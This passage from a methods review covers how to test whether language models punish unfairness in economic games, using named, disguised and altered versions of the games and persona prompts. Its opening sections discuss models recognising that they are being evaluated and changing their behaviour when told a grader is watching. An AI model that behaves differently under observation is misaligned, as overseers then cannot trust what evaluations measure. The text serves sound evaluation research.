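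Nayan and colleagues also added different sentences to harmful requests. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of the requests as originally written, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The two added sentences have nearly opposite meanings but similar effects. If a model behaves differently when a prompt names an experiment, the change could likewise come from adding any serious-sounding sentence. The prompt that doesn't name the experiment therefore needs an extra sentence too, such as "This is a decision task with two participants."

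*Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the measured bias in almost all the models shown. The paper argues that hidden awareness of the test was therefore unlikely to have caused the bias, because a model that already knew it was being tested should not react to the note. By the same argument, if naming the ultimatum game makes no difference, the model may already have recognised it. A recall probe with the same unnamed rules, run in a separate conversation, can show whether the model is able to recognise the game.

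Reading the model's written reasoning is a less reliable check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a model's statements about being tested as a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, since it may recognise one without saying so in writing. Researchers can also measure recognition inside the model, but *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that the ranking of models by awareness changes with the prompt. Repeating the measurement with one prompt can't correct this, so researchers need many differently worded prompts.

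### A game with and without its name

The closest test in an economic game uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, defecting always earns more, whatever the other player does. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models each play 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with instructions to maximise their own payoff.

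Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the game and in 51% when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task, though the second figure varied greatly from run to run. The prompt that named the game also stated the theoretical answer, that both players defect, but cooperation was still only 3% when just that statement was removed. The name seems to have led the model to follow the theory rather than how people actually play. Naming the ultimatum game could similarly make a model accept more low offers, because many accounts of that game begin with the theory.

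The three larger models cooperated in 100% of rounds, whether or not the game was named. When the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect" were renamed "Circle" and "Square", their cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. Their perfect cooperation therefore depended on the words for the actions and wasn't a standing disposition. Removing a game's title doesn't hide the game if the actions keep their usual names.

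Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found signs that a model recognized the prisoner's dilemma without being given its name. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play the unnamed game, but kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". They estimated which words the model's internal activity was making it more likely to write. Words such as "strategy" and a Chinese phrase for "some players" kept appearing, and in one round the model's reasoning included the question of whether the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy in the game.

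Words related to punishment also appeared in 70% of the reasoning segments when the opponent copied the model's last move and in 56% when the opponent always defected. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret these words as concern about being punished. They didn't test whether removing these internal signals changed the model's choices, so the signals may accompany the decisions without causing them.

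### Applying the design to the ultimatum game

In the basic version of the ultimatum game, the model receives an offer of $2 out of $10, and the researcher varies the game's name and content independently, as Bose did. In a fifth condition, the researcher keeps the textbook rules but calls the game a "dictator game", the name of a different experiment in which one player divides the money and the other has no say.

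The table gives the expected rejection rate under each explanation if no other factor affects the model's choices. These rates assume that the model has mainly learned the human result. A model that had mainly learned the theory would accept offers where the recall or script explanation predicts rejection.

| Source of the punishing | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Disguised, unnamed | Disguised, named | Textbook, called a dictator game |
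|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | High if the wording is close to a published text | High | Low | Low | High if the wording is close |
| Script retrieval | High if the rules identify the game | High | Low if the disguise works | High | Lower if the name outweighs the rules |
| Following a hint in the name | Low | Little change | Low | Little change | Low |
| Absorbed tendency | High | High | High if the story sounds unfair | Same as unnamed | High |
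| Character | Depends on the character | May move towards a typical participant | Depends on the character | May move towards a typical participant | Depends on the character |
| Trained habits | Depends on training | Same as unnamed | Depends on training | Same as unnamed | Little change |
| Motive | High | High | High | High | High |

Following hints is one of the habits that instruction tuning teaches, but it needs its own row because it predicts a different result from the other habits. Unlike "conformity experiment", the name "ultimatum game" doesn't mention the response being studied, so a researcher can add a version called "a study of how people reject unfair offers". If only this name increases rejections, the model is probably following the hint. An increase with "ultimatum game" alone suggests that the model is following a script.

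An absorbed tendency and a motive would produce almost the same results in this table, so the design can rule out a standing disposition but can't establish a motive. To tell an absorbed tendency from a motive, researchers have to change what a rejection achieves.

Suppose a model rejects a $2 offer in 70% of trials when the prompt names the experiment and 20% when it doesn't. At most about 20 of those 70 points could reflect a standing disposition, and some of the 20 may come from recognising the rules. A 50-point gap is easy to detect. With 160 trials in each condition, the margin of error for a difference between rates near 50% is about 11 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes roughly 770 trials per condition. These figures assume that trials are independent, so a researcher should spread the trials over many wordings.

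The offers should also range from $0 to $10, as they did in Aher and colleagues' study. If naming the experiment increases rejections of an equal split as much as rejections of a $2 offer, it has made the model more likely to reject offers in general, not more sensitive to unfairness.

Hiding the name creates a different problem. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) warns that when each prompt shows only one condition of an experiment, the model may fill in missing details differently across conditions. For example, it might assume that the proposer is hostile when it sees a $1 offer, but a friend when it sees a $5 offer. Stating in every prompt that the players are strangers who will never meet again reduces this guesswork.

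### Applying it to free riders

For the public goods game, the researcher can use the earlier example with three full contributors and one free rider. The model is one of the contributors and can pay 1 token to remove 3 from any other player. In a second round, the model has contributed only 10 tokens and everyone else 20, so that it can punish players more generous than itself.

The choice of name matters more here than in the ultimatum game. "Public goods game" is fairly neutral, and the models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment preferred rewards to punishment although their instructions used it. "A study of altruistic punishment" gives away the expected response. "A study of antisocial punishment" can serve as the wrong name, because it refers to punishing generous players and not free riders. Each explanation then predicts a different pattern:

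- **Recall** produces the published pattern of punishment only if the instructions stay close to a published text.
- **Script retrieval** produces punishment of the free rider once the name or the rules identify the game, and much less if a disguise hides both.
- **Following a hint** produces punishment under either name that mentions it, and punishment of the generous players under the wrong one.
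- **An absorbed tendency** produces punishment of the free rider under every name, as long as the story makes contributing nothing sound unfair.
- **A character** punishes as its description suggests, so an agreeable one may spare the free rider whatever the name.
- **Trained habits** could reduce punishment wherever the prompt uses that word, since it sounds like harm.
- **A motive** to reduce inequality or to make free riders pay produces punishment of the free rider under every name and spares the generous players. A spiteful motive might spare nobody.

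In both games, the researcher has to separate refusing the task from declining an offer or declining to punish. A program that searches for words of refusal might wrongly count "I can't take part in this" as a rejection of $2. Fehr and Gächter's neutral phrase, "assigning points", should reduce such refusals, but some will probably remain, and they can make conditions look different when they aren't.

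Suppose a model punishes the free rider in 60 of 100 trials whether or not the prompt names the experiment, but refuses 24 trials with the name and 14 without it, close to the refusal rates Bose found for the textbook groups. Leaving out the refusals gives punishment rates of 60 / 76 = 79% with the name and 60 / 86 = 70% without it, a 9-point difference that comes entirely from the refusals. If the model would have punished in every trial it refused, the rates would be 84% and 74%, and if it would have punished in none of them, both rates would be 60%.

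## Disguising the game and changing its payoffs

A model may recognise the ultimatum game by its rules even when the game isn't named. Researchers can disguise the game by changing its story and labels while keeping the same choices and payoffs. They can also alter its payoffs or rules so that the well-known response no longer fits.

If a model punishes unfairness because of a motive, it should make the same choice when the game is disguised, but a different one when the payoffs are changed so that its usual choice no longer serves that motive. A model that is imitating should often do the reverse, changing its choice in the disguised game and keeping it when the payoffs change.

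The method comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in a usual and a changed version. In the changed versions, for example, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Both versions required the same reasoning, so a model with a general skill should have done about equally well on both. The models beat chance on most of the changed tasks, but did consistently worse than on the usual ones. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

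The researchers could count mistakes in addition because a sum has a right answer in any base. Neither accepting nor rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 is a mistake, so a researcher has to work out in advance what each explanation predicts.

### Two firms and a delivery slot

Suppose two courier firms, Alder and Birch, can save $10 in fees by sharing a delivery slot. Alder's manager drafts an agreement that gives Alder $8 and Birch $2. Birch's manager can sign it or decline, and there is no time for a second draft. If she declines, the slot goes to someone else and neither firm saves anything. This is the ultimatum game with an offer of $2 out of $10.

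In the altered version, Alder can use the slot alone if Birch declines. Alder still saves its $8, so declining costs only Birch, as in the earlier example where the proposer kept the $8 after a rejection. Economists have studied people in a game with this rule. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* calls it the impunity game.

The researcher also needs to test the altered payoffs in textbook wording, to separate the effect of the story from that of the payoffs. The table gives predictions for a model that rejects a $2 offer in the ordinary ultimatum game.

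| Source of the rejection | Delivery slot, original payoffs | Textbook wording, altered payoffs | Delivery slot, altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Has no published answer to repeat | Rejects if most of the wording is familiar | Has no published answer to repeat |
| Script retrieval | Rejects if it recognises the game | Rejects | Rejects if it recognises the game |
| Absorbed tendency | Rejects if the story sounds unfair | Often rejects | Often rejects if the story sounds unfair |
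| Inequity aversion | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Spite | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Inequity aversion and spite predict the same choices here, but a different change to the payoffs can distinguish them. Suppose the draft now offers each side $5, and if Birch declines, it earns $4 elsewhere while Alder gets nothing. An inequity-averse manager signs, since signing brings more money and splits it equally, but a spiteful manager may decline, because giving up $1 costs Alder $5.

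A simple formula for spite is U = x − σy, where *x* is one's own payoff, *y* is the other player's, and σ is the strength of the spite. Signing is then worth 5 − 5σ and declining is worth 4, so the manager declines if σ is above 0.2. In the ordinary game, a player rejects $2 out of $10 if 2 − 8σ is negative, which requires σ to be above 0.25. By this formula, anyone spiteful enough to reject the $2 would also decline the equal split.

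### An ultimatum game in which rejecting pays

Few published experiments disguise or alter a punishment game. The invented tasks in Bose's benchmark work like disguises, but none of his main experiments involves punishment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) comes closest. It tested 12 open models on several economic games, each in an ordinary, a disguised and an altered version.

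In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 of the 100 points. A responder who wants only points should therefore reject anything below 40, while one who copies the usual human behavior should reject offers below about 30. The two act differently only for offers between 30 and 40. When the models played both roles, seven of the nine never faced an offer in that range, so he gave the responders a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games for each offer.

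The table gives the thresholds of five models. They appear to be the highest offer that each model still rejected.

| Model | Ordinary game | Rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |

R1-Distill, the only model in the study with reasoning training, rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in over 95% of games when rejecting earned it 40, and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions of the game, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game, including equal splits. A high rejection rate in the altered game could therefore mean that a model follows the payoffs or that it rejects offers regardless of their size.

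Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary. When rejecting earned 40 points, the model rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting would have. But it had no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memorised boundary should have appeared first. Perhaps the model only considered rejecting offers when it was rewarded for doing so, and then used the familiar boundary.

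Bin Tareaf counts only a threshold that moves with the incentive as evidence of anything like a preference over outcomes, and he credits one model, R1-Distill, with such a threshold. But R1-Distill's threshold of 40 is what a responder who cares only about points would choose, so it is good evidence that the model uses the payoffs but no evidence that it has a motive to punish.

A responder who also cares about the proposer's payoff will often have a threshold somewhere else. Suppose the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, and let *s* be the responder's share, below one half. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting is worth 0.4 − 0.4β, because the responder is now ahead by 0.4. She therefore rejects when:

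s < (α + 0.4(1 − β)) / (1 + 2α)

Suppose a responder rejects anything below a third in the ordinary game. If she copied that threshold, it stays at 33 points when the payoffs change. If it comes from inequity aversion, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, it rises to 1.3 / 3, or 43 points. If it comes from spite, with σ = 0.5, it rises to 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 points, so she rejects an equal split.

Inequity aversion fits Qwen2.5-7B's choices quite well. With an α of 1.2 and a β of 0.3, the threshold for accepting is 35 points in the ordinary game, where the model switched from rejecting to accepting between 33 and 37, and 44 in the altered game, where it switched between 40 and 45. An α of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 fit Qwen3-14B's choices equally well. That model accepted 37 points although rejecting paid 40, which would be a mistake for a player who cared only about points but makes sense for one who dislikes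 leaving the other player with nothing.

This is weak evidence of a motive, because two adjustable numbers can fit many pairs of thresholds. Qwen3-14B also responded to details that don't affect outcomes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt.

Under the formula with β below 1, paying the responder to reject can only raise her threshold, so inequity aversion cannot explain why the thresholds of Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral fell. It also cannot explain why Mistral rejected an equal split in the ordinary game.

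The altered prisoner's dilemma gives a simpler example of a copied response. People who play the ordinary game for a known number of rounds tend to defect in the last one, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models separately whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict any of the behavior he measured. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and R1-Distill completed only part of the tests. More capable models might respond to the payoffs more consistently.

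### Making the usual response wrong

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the labels and payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, separately and together. Each pair of players played 16 rounds. The models included DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and several versions of Claude.

In the ordinary version of the game, each player earns 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 6 and the other earns 1. The disguised version keeps these payoffs but calls the actions "stag" and "hare". The altered version keeps the usual labels but takes its payoffs from another game, the stag hunt. Each player now earns 6 if both cooperate, and a player who defects alone earns 4.

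Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64 points against a copy of itself in the ordinary game because both copies cooperated in every round. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scored 32 because both copies always defected. Georgousis and colleagues report that new labels hardly affected the stronger models but made Mistral Large less consistent. Changing the payoffs produced larger differences. Many models moved towards cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 stayed more cautious.

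The figures for the new labels are doubtful. The appendix table for that version shows models scoring 96 points against copies of themselves, but two players can average at most 64 with these payoffs. An average of 96 is possible with the stag hunt payoffs, so the table probably belongs to one of the altered versions.

The altered game also tests some models better than others. Claude 3.7 already cooperated, and the new payoffs make cooperation more attractive, so that model could score well without noticing the change. Models that usually defect, such as Claude Sonnet 4, have a reason to switch to cooperating under the new payoffs, but not a decisive one. If *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 6q + (1 − q) points on average and defecting earns 4q + 2(1 − q). Cooperating is better only if *q* is above one third, so a cautious player can reasonably keep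 defecting.

A researcher should therefore first find out how a model usually responds, and then change the payoffs so that this response no longer serves the proposed motive. If the model rejects low offers, the researcher could make rejection harmless to the proposer. If it accepts every offer, the researcher would need to reward rejection, though a switch to rejecting would show only that the model responds to payoffs.

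Georgousis and colleagues also changed rock-paper-scissors, where the usual advice is to play each move a third of the time. They tripled the amount that paper wins from rock. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, a balanced strategy must now satisfy −3p + s = 0, 3r − s = 0 and p − r = 0, which means playing rock and paper 20% of the time each and scissors 60%. Many models still played each move about a third of the time. They may have been repeating the textbook answer for the standard game, or they may have been unable to work out the new one.

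### When the model sees through the disguise

A disguise can change every name in a game and still be easy to see through. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this with tic-tac-toe, the game in which two players try to get three marks in a row. They compared ordinary play with four disguises:

- **Hidden tic-tac-toe** replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the game's name.
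- **Magic square** has players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9. The first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15, so this is tic-tac-toe without a board.
- **Magic square plus 5** adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30.
- **The river story** turns the numbers into lengths of jumps, and a player has to cross a river of width 15 in exactly three of them.

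Rada and Lisý then counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Hidden | Magic square | Magic square plus 5 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 83% | 93% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.8% | 92% | 26% | 19% |

These figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a game without naming it. The models usually recognised the game even when it was disguised as a magic square, which looks nothing like the standard board. They could have learned the connection from text or worked it out from the rules.

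The disguises affected play much less than recognition. Against a perfect opponent, Gemini made a best possible move 95.6% of the time in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 99.1% in magic square plus 5. GPT-5 nano's rate fell from 88.0% to 78.5%. Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall, because models can still use what they know about tic-tac-toe once they recognise it. Gemini played well with little sign of recognising the game, which is better evidence of reasoning.

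The delivery-slot story is probably closer to hidden tic-tac-toe than to the river story, because one party still makes a single offer that the other can only accept or refuse. If a recall probe shows that the model recognizes the ultimatum game in the story, its stable behavior may come from a script.

Disguising a game more heavily makes it harder for a model to recognise, but also harder to understand and more likely to seem like a different situation.

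### When the story changes what is fair

Declining a bad contract is normal in business, while refusing a gift of $2 from a stranger may seem petty. But Birch's manager has a duty to her firm, which could be a reason to take any profit. So even a model with a motive for punishing unfairness may reject less often in the delivery-slot story, because the relationship has changed.

Earlier work found large effects of this kind. Lorè and Heydari compared how models respond to a game's structure and to its social setting, such as a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their study, GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting and showed little abstract reasoning about the game, while LLaMa-2 and GPT-4 were better at it. These models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

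The researcher should use several stories, such as two neighbours sharing a skip or two bands sharing a rehearsal room, and ask a separate group of people how unfair the $2 share seems in each. If the model rejects the share more often in the stories people rate as more unfair, it is responding to the social meaning of the offer, as we would expect if it had absorbed a tendency to punish unfairness. Rejections should vary less between stories if the model's motive concerns only payoffs, though they might also vary if its motive is to punish intentional unfairness.

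Rewording a game can change a model's behavior even when the story and payoffs stay the same. In Bin Tareaf's study, presenting the same information in a different form significantly changed behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes of content, such as a new persona or a moral description of the actions, did so in 56 of 111. Researchers should therefore attribute a disguise's effect to the story only if it is larger than the effect of a trivial edit.

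### Weak reasoning can look like a missing motive

A model may also fail to respond to altered payoffs because it cannot work out what they imply. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared famous games with games that had newly generated random payoffs. In the new games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the model has to give each player a strategy that the other can hardly exploit. A game counted as solved if at least one of four attempts came close enough to such a solution.

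Qwen3.5-9B did well on the famous games. On the new ones, it solved 34% with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Many of the two-action games were fairly easy, since a rule that picks the action with the best worst case solved 72% of them. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success rate from 34% to 10%, perhaps because it fitted the new games to the examples.

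Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to recall of textbook solutions. This is plausible, but besides being less familiar than the famous games, many of the new ones require exact probabilities for each action. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also produced a valid answer in the required format only 8% of the time, so its near-zero score is a poor measure of its reasoning.

Further training on correct solutions to two- and three-action games raised the smaller model's success rate on five-action games from 2% to 61%. It had failed earlier because it either could not calculate the answer or could not write it in the required form, so those failures do not show that it was indifferent to the payoffs.

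The altered delivery-slot game needs far less calculation, but a model could still miss the new rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues checked for this problem in their own tasks by adding a simple question about the changed conditions. In the base 9 task, for instance, they asked for the number after a given one. For the delivery slot, the researcher could ask how much each firm saves if Birch declines. This question belongs in a separate conversation, as a recall probe does.

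If a model answers that Alder gets nothing, its refusal may still be an attempt to punish, based on a misunderstanding. If it correctly answers that Alder still saves $8 but refuses, a misunderstanding is less likely, and the refusal looks more like a script, a general tendency or an expression of anger.

### Comparing the change with people's

People's choices also depend on the story and the rules. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports that people reject unfair offers less often in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, but that some still reject them. A model that sometimes declines in the altered delivery-slot game may therefore be at least as humanlike as one that always signs.

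Researchers disagree about why people reject offers in such games. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* explains that people may reject offers because of their preferences about outcomes, or because anger overrides those preferences. Its title favors the first explanation, while *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* uses modified ultimatum games to argue that emotion can be enough to cause rejection.

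The working definition of a motive excludes anger that ignores consequences, so some human rejections might fail the test too. If Alder's manager never learns that Birch declined, declining can't serve as a protest either, so this version comes closest to isolating a reaction with no further purpose.

The fairest comparison is between the model's change and the human change:

extra change = (model's rate after − before) − (people's rate after − before)

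Suppose a model's rejection rate falls from 70% in the textbook game to 45% in the delivery-slot story, while people's rate falls from 70% to 50%. The model's drop is large, but only 5 points larger than people's. With 200 people and 200 independent model trials in each version, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the model may be no more sensitive to the story than people are.

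This comparison needs people to play the changed games too. Bin Tareaf compared his models with published human results for the ordinary games, but had none for the changed ones. His study can show whether models follow the new payoffs, but not whether they do so more or less than people would.

### Certifying that a game is new

Changing a famous game may produce another known game. The altered delivery-slot game has the same rules as the impunity game, and a model may have read that people reject offers less often in that game. A model that accepts the $2 could be copying that human response.

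Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that researchers certify a game as new before testing a model on it. They would fix its payoffs and names, then search major public collections of text, including web pages, research papers and course materials, to confirm that neither appears. Certifying the game first prevents anyone from later blaming an inconvenient result on hidden contamination.

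The proposal is part of a theory about how people and models differ. Teo describes human choices as the classical answer plus a correction, δ, that reflects people's limited ability to calculate. In the ultimatum game, δ accounts for the rejections. He argues that models retrieve the classical answer in famous games, so their δ should be close to zero. In a new game they have to calculate, and their errors should differ from people's. A humanlike δ from a model in a certified new game would count against the theory.

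The theory's claim that models simply retrieve the classical answer in the ordinary ultimatum game looks doubtful, because many models reject low offers there. Teo says that models can copy human deviations when a prompt invites them to, but the prompts in several of the rejection and punishment experiments contained no obvious invitation. Certification could be useful even if the theory is wrong.

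Teo also suggests presenting each game in at least five paraphrases. He expects human deviations to stay stable, with a standard deviation below 20% of the mean, and copied deviations to vary more. The tic-tac-toe results suggest that this test will not always work, because a model that recognises a game despite the rewording can copy the same answer each time.

For the delivery-slot game, the researcher would search for the firms' names together with the story and exact payoffs, and then for the same rules described in different words. It is easy to confirm that invented names are new, but the model may still know the game's structure. The search for the rules therefore matters more, though it has the same limits as other searches of public text.

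A certified game can rule out recall of a published result more convincingly than a new story can, but it can't rule out a tendency the model absorbed in training. Certification lasts only until the researcher publishes the game and later models train on the paper. To repeat the test, researchers could generate new games with a program, as *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) does for strategic reasoning, and certify a fresh sample each time.

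## Persona and emotion prompts as controls

A model's choice may depend on which character it is playing, even in a game that nobody has written about. Researchers can test this by keeping the game the same and changing the persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of person or agent to be. They then measure how much the model's punishment of unfairness changes between personas.

### One game, five players

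A researcher could run a single round of the ultimatum game, with an offer of $2 out of $10, using five different prompt openings and changing nothing else.

| Opening | What a model playing the part would do |
|---|---|
| No persona | Depends on its training |
| "You are an ordinary person." | Could go either way, since some people reject such an offer and many accept it |
| "You are an AI system." | Hard to predict, since writing about AI includes both cold calculators and obliging assistants |
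| "You are a fair-minded person." | Probably reject |
| "You are a selfish person." | Accept, since $2 is more than nothing |

Short prompt openings make better controls than long ones. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that call the model "a decision maker", "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. The prompts differ by a single word, so any reliable difference in giving must come from that word. A longer description, such as "you stand up to people who exploit you", comes close to telling the model what to do. Bose's skeptical persona had the same problem.

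If the rejection rate changes a lot between personas, that shows the model can predict how different people would play and will play as any of them on request. This is weak evidence against a motive, because people can do the same. Most participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could probably have answered as a miser would if asked, and still have resented free riders in the real game.

A small change is harder to interpret. The model may have a firm disposition, it may have ignored the persona, or it may have already accepted every offer, so a selfish persona couldn't make it accept more. The researcher therefore needs to check a second choice that the persona should affect, such as the offer the model makes as proposer. If a selfish persona lowers those offers but doesn't change the model's rejections, the persona has had an effect, but the model's response to low offers is fixed. That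 response could come from a script or a motive, and changing the payoffs is a better way to tell which.

### Personas that contain the answer

In an early study, *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to impersonate one of two responders, "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry "who cares a lot about fairness". For each whole-dollar offer out of $10, GPT-4 continued the sentence "Jerry decides to" ten times. The researchers then trained a small neural network on each Jerry's answers and had it play against a proposer program that learned by trial and error. The network based on the ordinary Jerry rejected offers below 20%, and the proposer settled on keeping $8. Against the network based on the fair Jerry, the proposer settled on roughly equal splits.

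These results come from the trained networks, not from GPT-4's own play, and GPT-4 never played without a persona. They were compared with a network that learned only to earn money and accepted any split. The study shows that GPT-4 could describe two kinds of responder, but it doesn't show which of them, if either, GPT-4 resembled by default.

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, used much more detailed personas. They built each one from the results of a different person in a survey where 1,000 people in the United States made choices for real money. One version of the personas listed 21 measured traits, such as patience, trust and attitudes to risk, and another listed six. Three models then played the ultimatum game with the instructions from Lin and colleagues' classroom experiments, and responded to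 1,000 offers drawn from those experiments.

Without a persona, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins out of 100. With personas, they rejected unfair offers more often, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between each model's responses and the human ones, multiplied by 100. This distance reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other.

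| Model | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

The best persona for each model reduced this distance by 58 to 69%. For proposers, the reduction was only 14 to 33%.

The responders' improvement is large, but much of it may come from personas that describe the behavior being tested. The 21 traits include each person's willingness to punish and their dislike of having less than others. A model that rejects an unfair offer after reading that someone punishes unfairness is applying that description. Researchers could remove these traits and run the game again to find out how much the others contribute.

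Part of the improvement may also come from variety alone. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so without personas the 1,000 simulated responders all had nearly the same threshold. Giving them different personas spread the thresholds out, and even randomly invented traits might have produced a smoother, more humanlike curve. We also can't check whether a persona plays like the person it is based on, because the people surveyed were not the ones in the classroom experiments.

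Researchers can also vary a trait by degrees. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) reports that a model gave more in the dictator game as the researchers strengthened two of three personality traits, one of them honesty-humility. The traits also had the same order of importance as in human studies. This matches human results more closely than a simple contrast between selfish and generous does, but a model could have learned the order from writing about honest and dishonest people.

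Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, went further and wrote the punishing itself into the prompts. Eight agents in two groups met in a simulated café or pub and shared the bill, so anyone who ordered the expensive meal passed part of its cost on to the others. Each agent had one of four strategies:

- A cooperator-punisher always orders the cheap meal and punishes those who don't.
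- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and the cheap one from then on.
- A moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both the people who don't and the people who fail to punish them.

Agents punished each other by scolding, which took some points from the punisher and usually more from the target. The agents followed their strategies, and explicit punishment helped cooperation to spread. This is evidence that models can follow an instruction to punish, but not that they have a motive to. The spread of the strategies isn't evidence of a motive either, because a formula set the probability that one agent would copy another's strategy based on their points. The study is more useful as a check on ability. If a model punishes free riders when instructed to but never by default, the lack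 of punishment can't be due to inability.

### Personas that leave the choice open

A general description of a selfish person doesn't specify how that person responds to a low offer. Ferraz and colleagues gave 17 open models a persona with one of five levels of the "dark factor" of personality, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. The lowest level described someone who rarely harms others and values fairness, and the highest described someone ruthless and willing to harm others for personal gain. As proposers, the models offered either €20 or €8 out of €40. As responders, they always received the €8 offer.

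| | Level 1 (least selfish) | Level 3 | Level 5 (most selfish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers who made the fair offer | 91.2% | 42.2% | 16.8% |
| Responders who accepted €8 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 75.4% |

The offers show that the persona influenced the models. Acceptance changed much less, rising at first and then falling at the highest levels. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters less for responders because their payoffs leave little to interpret, and that safety training may explain the fall.

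Another possible reason is that each description can support either accepting or rejecting the offer. A ruthless person who wants money takes the €8, but one who enjoys doing harm may give it up to cost the proposer €32. Someone who values fairness may reject the offer, but someone who avoids harming others may accept it. This would also fit the contrast with Kitadai and colleagues' study, where the personas described punishment directly and changed responders' behavior more than proposers'.

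The averages don't show how much the models differed. Five of the 17 accepted every offer at every persona level, while an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 accepted only 19.6%. Persona level alone accounted for just 4% of the variation in responses, but its interaction with the model accounted for another 26%, so personas affected some responders, though not all in the same direction. When Ferraz and colleagues stated explicitly what each level meant for the payoffs, acceptance in the five models they retested rose with selfishness, but it also moved further from the human rates.

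Ferraz and colleagues write in their introduction that people with darker personalities accept unfair offers more readily, but in their results they report that such people reject them more often. So we can't tell from the study whether the prompts changed the models' responses in the same direction that these traits change people's.

The models' explanations changed more consistently than their choices. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of explanations at the lowest level and 9% at the highest. Ferraz and colleagues see this as a gap between reasoning and behavior, but the prompt asked for the decision before the justification. Unless a model had reasoned before answering, its explanation could not have affected its choice and may simply have expressed that choice in the character's words.

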